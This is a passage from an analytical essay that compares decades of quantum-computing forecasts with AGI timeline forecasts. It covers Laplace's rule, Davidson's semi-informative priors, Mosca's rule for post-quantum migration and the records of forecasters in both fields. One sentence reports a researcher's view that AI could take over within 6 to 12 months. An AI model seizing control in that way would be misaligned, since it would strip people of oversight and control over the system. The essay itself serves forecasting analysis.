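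| Gershteyn and Alber, June 2026 | "About a one-in-six chance" of a codebreaking machine by 2035 | Open |

Only three of these forecasts have passed their dates, and whether one of them was right depends on a definition. That is too few to say which kind of forecaster does best. Enthusiasts set the two goals that were clearly missed, and both target dates were too early. The disputed forecast came from a trend line, and if it was wrong, its date was too late.

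Waiting will also leave some disagreements between forecasters unresolved. Suppose 2035 arrives without a codebreaking machine. A forecaster who had given the machine a 49% chance would have put 51% on this outcome, and one who had given it 8% would have put 92% on it. The result would favour the second forecaster by less than two to one, whereas the machine's arrival would favour the first by about six to one. A long wait is therefore only weak evidence against people who gave moderately high chances, and they can keep making such forecasts for years without being clearly wrong.

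Forecasts of intermediate steps are more informative because they can be checked sooner. Aaronson's comes due first, although he hedged it so heavily that failure would hardly count against him. Success would be meaningful even if the number factored were as small as 15, because it would show that the machine can correct its errors while it computes. For the same reason, his milestone avoids the objection he raises in *Before we start on quantum* (Aaronson, 2026), where he compares judging the field by its factoring record to dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not produced even a tiny nuclear explosion.

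### Deadlines for replacing encryption

In spring 2026 Google set a 2029 deadline for moving to post-quantum encryption, and the internet company Cloudflare chose the same year. Until then many organisations had been working towards 2035. *Yikes, Encryption’s Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026), from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, traces Google's decision to two new papers that lowered estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break current encryption.

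Such a deadline depends on how much damage a failure would do and how long the replacement takes, as well as on when encryption might fall. It is still easy to read as a prediction that encryption will fall in 2029. *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, moves straight from Google's deadline to saying that breaking RSA could be feasible within five years.

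A rule named after Michele Mosca, one of the survey's authors, makes this explicit. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until a codebreaking machine exists. There is a problem whenever

x + y > z,

because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine is ready. If a hospital's records must stay private for 15 years and the replacement takes three, the hospital is exposed to any machine built within 18 years, or by 2044. Even Gershteyn and Alber's forecast gives that a chance of more than 30%. The hospital should start now, whether or not anyone expects a machine by 2029.

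Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or approved a payment, are less urgent to replace under this rule. An attacker who can forge a signature in 2040 gains nothing from recording one in 2026 if everyone has stopped accepting the old kind by then. For signatures, x is therefore close to zero, and only the time needed to replace them matters.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had relied on this difference in a draft article, which recommended switching message encryption to post-quantum methods at once but taking more time over signatures, because post-quantum signatures are much larger and fit badly into existing systems. He gave up that position after the same two papers, and explained why in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026). He admits that he does not follow all of the physics in those papers. But he argues that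 a non-expert who has heard the experts' warnings cannot reasonably put the chance of a codebreaking machine by 2030 below 1%, and that this is too much risk to leave users exposed to. He would reach the same conclusion even if the most likely outcome were no such machine in our lifetimes.

The National Academies had made a similar argument in 2019. Their committee considered a codebreaking quantum computer highly unexpected within a decade, but called for work on post-quantum encryption to start as soon as possible because replacing a web standard takes more than ten years.

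Someone who will not accept even a 1% risk would set the same deadline whether they thought the chance was 5% or 50%, so we can't infer their estimate from the deadline. Valsorda nevertheless lists Google's 2029 date among the expert warnings that changed his mind. If other companies copy the date, many independent groups may seem to expect a machine by 2029, when most of them are responding to the same two papers. Google is a partial exception because it also builds quantum computers, and its security staff may know about its unpublished results.

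## What can AGI forecasters learn from this case?

Quantum computing took anywhere from 7 years to more than 44, depending on which events mark its start and end, so anyone using it as a guide to AGI first has to choose those events.

| End point | From Feynman's paper (1982) | From Deutsch's universal machine (1985) | From Shor's algorithm (1994) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First small machine: IBM factors 15 with seven qubits (2001) | 19 years | 16 years | 7 years |
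| Quantum advantage: Google's first claim (2019) | 37 years | 34 years | 25 years |
| Error correction that clearly improves with size: Google (2024) | 42 years | 39 years | 30 years |
| Code-breaking machine: not built by December 2026 | More than 44 years | More than 41 years | More than 32 years |

Some of these pairings are fairer than others. The natural start for codebreaking is 1994. Feynman never proposed it, so counting from 1982 adds twelve years in which nobody was working toward it. He did propose a simulator of physics, and laboratories had narrow versions of one about two decades later.

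The project in the bottom row is unfinished, so we know only its minimum length. Statisticians call such data right-censored. Recording it as a 32-year project would understate how long it takes, and omitting it because it is unfinished would make difficult technologies in general look faster to develop than they are.

### A forecast from waiting time alone

Taking the outside view means forecasting a project from how long similar projects took instead of from its own details. The simplest version uses only the number of years that have passed without success. It relies on the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow.

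The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), as if the record also contained one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Multiplying the chances of failure for the next k years and subtracting the result from 1 gives

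chance of success within k years = k / (n + k + 1).

| Counting from | Failed years | Code-breaking machine by the end of 2029 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 32 | 3/36, or 8% | 10/43, or 23% |
| 1982 | 44 | 3/48, or 6% | 10/55, or 18% |

The ten-year figures are a little below the 28% to 49% in the latest expert survey. The three-year figures are harder to reconcile with the hardware specialists who told Aaronson that such a machine ought to be possible by around 2029. The specialists gave no probability, but 8% means odds of about 11 to 1 against, so a forecaster should move from 8% to 50% on hearing them only if their statement is about 11 times as likely when the machine is coming by 2029 as when it isn't. People who build quantum computers would probably sound hopeful either way, so their opinion alone is unlikely to be such strong evidence. The experiments behind that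 opinion are stronger evidence, but they show that error correction works without showing that anyone can build thousands of times more hardware in three years.

Laplace's rule leaves out those experiments. It also leaves out the fall in gate error rates, the thousandfold drop in the estimated number of qubits needed, and the growth in funding, all of which suggest a higher chance. Other evidence it leaves out, such as the size of current machines, suggests a lower one. The largest neutral-atom computer has only about a twentieth of the atoms in the smallest published design for a code-breaking machine, yet the rule gives a 3% chance that one will be built in 2027 alone.

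Each year without success also pushes the rule's forecast back by two years. After 32 failures, it gives an even chance of success within another 33 years, or by 2059. If 2027 passes without success, that date moves to 2061. Someone who can see progress should often bring the date forward instead. People ask Aaronson why he used to deny that scalable quantum computing was imminent and now says it plausibly is, which a friend compared to asking why he gave his age as 35 a decade ago and gives it as 45 now.

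The worst problem with the rule is its starting assumption. In 1994, the rule would have given a 50% chance of a code-breaking machine within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is too high for anyone who knew the hardware to have believed.

### How Davidson applied the rule to AGI

The best-known attempt to repair the method is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He then asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived.

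Laplace's rule, with 64 failed years, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this far too high, for the reason that spoils the rule for quantum computing: it starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. He replaced the rule with a family of rules that have four adjustable inputs:

- **The start date**, before which failure tells us very little.
- **The definition of a trial**, such as a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in the total work done.
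- **The first-trial probability**, which is the chance of success in the first trial.
- **The number of virtual successes**, which sets how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule has one, and Davidson mostly kept that.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of success within k more trials is

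k / (N + n + k − 1),

which reduces to Laplace's rule when N is 2. A first-trial probability of 1/N also means an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. The table sets Davidson's results for AGI beside what the same formula gives for a code-breaking machine, counting from 1994.

| First-trial probability | Even chance of success within | AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | Code-breaking machine by 2036, as seen from 2026 |
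|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% | 23% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 7% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 1% |

All the figures in the last column are based on the same 32 years of failure, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The estimate depends almost entirely on how hard the forecaster thought the problem was before anyone started. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, 32 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/332. Davidson similarly concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't arrive soon.

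To choose a first-trial probability, he looked at four groups of comparable cases. He considered the most informative group to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and estimated a probability between 1/300 and 1/50. He also looked at technologies that fields were still trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 of which are solved in a given year. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and called all of these arguments "fairly weak".

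Counting effort instead of years raises the estimates, because AI research was growing quickly and the next decade would contain far more work than an average past decade. At the central first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researcher-years, and 15% counting the computing power used to train the largest systems. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, from a weighted mix that also included a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

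The same change would affect the forecast for quantum computing. If the field does as much work in the next ten years as in the last 32, and each small unit of work counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance of a code-breaking machine within those ten years, up from 23% when each year counts as a trial.

*Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a plainer explanation of the method, quotes a commenter who argued that no clear-cut "first trial" exists and called the result useless. Davidson's reply to worries about trials is that nobody has to believe in them, because the formula amounts to a spread of guesses about how much total effort AGI will take. Models with several steps in sequence also gave similar answers after a few decades. He listed a more serious weakness, which is that the method excludes any evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is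 approaching. He acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. He meant the 8% as a starting point to be adjusted using that evidence, so quoting it as a forecast in December 2026 would ignore nearly six years of AI progress.

### When has AGI arrived?

A forecast of a code-breaking machine is easy to settle, because anyone can multiply two claimed factors and check whether they give the published number. Forecasts of "fault tolerance" or "quantum advantage" are harder to settle, as Sevilla and Riedel found when their formula and their description of the same milestone led to different answers. Most questions about AGI have this same problem.

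In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the several definitions of advanced AI used in the tournament and a later survey.

| What has to happen | Superforecasters' median answer |
|---|---|
| One system passes a two-hour Turing test against expert questioning, answers questions in many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and learns a hard Atari game quickly | Even chance by 2060 |
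| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 |
| World output in one year exceeds the previous record by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 |

The last two answers come from the survey, which had more respondents and no reward for accuracy, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference. The respondents were also inconsistent within the survey. They gave the 15% jump in output a 3.8% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, and the later figure can't be lower because it includes everything that happens by 2070.

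These definitions measure different things, though none is wrong. A system could pass the Atari test without affecting the economy, and the output test doesn't require any particular ability. A forecaster has to choose a definition before counting "failed years" for AGI, just as someone timing quantum computing has to choose a row of the duration table.

### Flat records, full marks and moving targets

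Gate error rates were a better measure of progress than the factoring record, because they improved steadily through decades in which the record hardly changed. Aaronson (2024), in *Quantum Computing: Between Hope and Hype*, recalled that in the late 1990s a two-qubit gate that worked half the time would have earned a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, and that several groups had since reached 99.9%. The estimate used earlier, a 10% error rate in 1996, implies a smaller improvement.

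AI benchmarks tend to fail at the other end, when scores approach the maximum. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A test at 94% has little room left to show further progress. Todd also says he had misread low scores. When ability grows at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible.

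Estimates of what is required also change in both fields. Gidney and others cut the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 from a billion to under a million, and other specialists could check their circuits. AI forecasters have much less evidence on which to base their estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their main measure was the time horizon, which is the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI can complete at a given success rate.

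Kokotajlo had assumed that the Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he cut that to one year because a new model had impressed him. This and several other changes moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. On a steady trend with his estimated doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

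Thresholds make extrapolation harder still. In quantum computing, a small improvement in gates can change what is possible if it brings a machine's error rate below the error-correction threshold, but theorists calculated that threshold long before any laboratory reached it. Many AI forecasters expect a similar change once AI can do most AI research, because each generation would then help to build the next, but nobody has calculated where that point lies. Opinions about how near it is differ widely. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many people remain sceptical.

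### Overclaiming in both fields

Quantum and AI companies have both had good reasons to exaggerate. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 12 of the loudest public predictions about AI. Five had come due by August 2026, and the only correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

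Todd judges company leaders more kindly, finding them only a little too optimistic. He says that anyone who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The two assessments are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late can count as a miss, and a list of the most prominent predictions will contain more bad ones than a fair sample would.

Some exaggeration comes from people who repeat a forecast. The specialists Aaronson heard from said a code-breaking machine "ought to be possible" by around 2029. *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026), an article on a post-quantum security site, says in its summary that they "now expect" one, although its headline calls this only plausible. Many more people repeat forecasts about AGI, so there are more chances for this kind of exaggeration.

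### Where the comparison breaks down

Quantum engineers know what would be enough to build a fault-tolerant machine because of the threshold theorem, which Preskill describes as firmly established by late 1996. They can list what they still need, such as more qubits and lower error rates, and measure how far they are from each. Aaronson said in 2024 that if progress continued at its current rate, either useful fault-tolerant machines would exist within a decade or something surprising would stop them. Finding such an obstacle would be a discovery about physics.

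No such theorem exists for AI, where nobody has proved that any amount of data and computing power will produce AGI. Participants in the 2022 tournament argued both that larger models would keep performing better and that this trend would break down, so that AGI would need new ideas. A forecaster can't settle which view is right by counting the parts still to be built. But the quantum theorem included no dates, and Google's clear demonstration came 28 years after the proofs, even though the goal was known and capable people were working towards it.

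Large numbers of people pay for AI products, which has never been true of quantum computing. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026. AI companies can spend this revenue on developing the next model, although they also depend on investors. Quantum computing still relies mainly on funding from investors and governments, who can lose interest.

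AI's progress is also spread over many tasks. An AI system far short of AGI can still write software and prove theorems, whereas a quantum computer 99% of the way to breaking RSA-2048 breaks no keys. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The next month, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Shtetl-Optimized*, the company released 372 major results in one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate answers.

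This breadth gives AI forecasters more evidence, but it can mislead them about AGI. A long list of solved tasks doesn't show how many remain, or whether they are of the same kind. Todd notes that, as he and most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. If AGI is defined by output, as in the tournament survey, there is still little sign of its arrival in the data.

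### Errors in opposite directions

The official quantum goals for 2007 and 2012 were met years late, but Todd's review of 18 months of AI forecasts found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure months early. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

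Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers found extremely aggressive, underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It had that company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

The two records cover different things, so they don't cancel out. The quantum goals were set five to ten years ahead, for machines that did not yet exist. Most of Todd's forecasts were for a year or two ahead and concerned scores and sales that were already rising. He attributes his errors to expecting that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall halfway back to the older, slower trend. A quantum forecaster who assumed in 2002 that recent momentum would continue made the opposite mistake.

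The timing of Todd's scoring also biases it slightly toward finding forecasts too low. He wrote in October, and many of the forecasts were for the end of December. If AI systems pass a predicted benchmark score early, the forecast is already too low, but a forecast can't be judged too high until its deadline. His own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Timing can't explain the largest misses, and the mathematics results would be the same whenever he scored them.

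Forecasters can't use the quantum record to derive a fixed number of years to add to predictions of AGI. It is a poor rule to assume that technology always arrives later than experts say, or always earlier.

### How much can one example tell us?

Few people have compared the two fields in any depth, and those who have mostly used AI to draw conclusions about quantum computing. The clearest case is Aaronson's 2024 talk, in which he said that practice in AI is "wildly ahead of theory", while practice in quantum computing is still catching up with the theory of the mid-1990s. He answered people who ask why they still don't have a quantum computer after 20 years by saying that neural networks were also an old idea that people had written off, and that they worked once the hardware was large enough. The commentator Anders Indset makes a cruder version of the argument in *I Called AGI Early. Now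 I'm Calling Quantum*. He says his 2018 timeline for AI was too conservative and concludes that quantum computing will also beat expectations, but being right about one technology is weak evidence about another.

Forecasters can reasonably draw lessons about AGI from quantum computing, a rare example of a hard technology with decades of dated forecasts, well-funded rivals and a goal precise enough to check. Its history shows that a sound theory and talented people don't guarantee fast progress. It also shows that a record that stops improving or a definition that changes can mislead forecasters, and those dangers don't depend on how similar qubits are to neural networks.

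A single unfinished project is only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose that ambitious projects come in two kinds, with a 3% or a 0.5% chance of success each year, and that a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be either. That gives AGI about a 16% chance within ten years. Suppose also that quantum computing is certain to be the same kind of project as AGI, which makes its record as informative as possible. A project of the faster kind would still be unfinished after 32 years 38% of the time, and one of the slower kind 85% of the time. Quantum computing's record would therefore lower the chance that AGI is of the faster kind from 50% to 31%, and the chance of AGI within ten years from 16% to 11%. In reality the two projects are only loosely alike, so the drop should be much smaller.

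Adding quantum computing to Davidson's list of 11 technologies would also change little. However long quantum computing takes, one more entry can move the list's median of 75 years at most halfway to the next-longest or next-shortest time. Adding it would still be useful, because the list contains only technologies that succeeded. Davidson tried to allow for the bias this creates, and he could measure it with a list that included unfinished and abandoned projects.

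Forecasters can also reach very different dates for AGI depending on which technology they compare it to. Someone who picks quantum computing because it is famously late has already assumed that AGI will be late too. Aaronson offers two other comparisons. Powered flight took more than a century after its principle was correctly stated, while programmable computers would have seemed fantastical in 1920 but existed a few decades later.

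### The two timelines are linked

Quantum computing is also no longer a separate case from AI, because AI now affects its progress. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Aaronson's account of using GPT-5 on a proof in quantum complexity theory. GPT-5 made mistakes and corrected them over several rounds, and Aaronson thought it could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write the whole paper. A little over a year later, AI had found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, and contestants were using AI agents to shrink the circuits for breaking elliptic-curve keys. Neural networks already decode errors in some of the best experiments.

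AI has mostly helped quantum computing with theory and software. Better circuits reduce the size of the machine needed, but a company still has to make the chips, trap the atoms and build the refrigerators, and AI has so far done less to speed up that work. Quantum computing seems to help AI less. Hadshar reports that some participants in the 2022 tournament thought quantum computers might accelerate AI, but the known quantum speedups for machine learning are modest.

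A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 should expect a code-breaking machine sooner than someone who doesn't, since AGI could take over much of the research. But expecting a code-breaking machine soon is only a weak reason to expect AGI soon, because the machine could be built without AGI. Forecasters who use Laplace's rule can easily miss how AGI would affect their forecast, because the rule treats the next ten years like the 32 years without success, and people did the research themselves in almost all of those.
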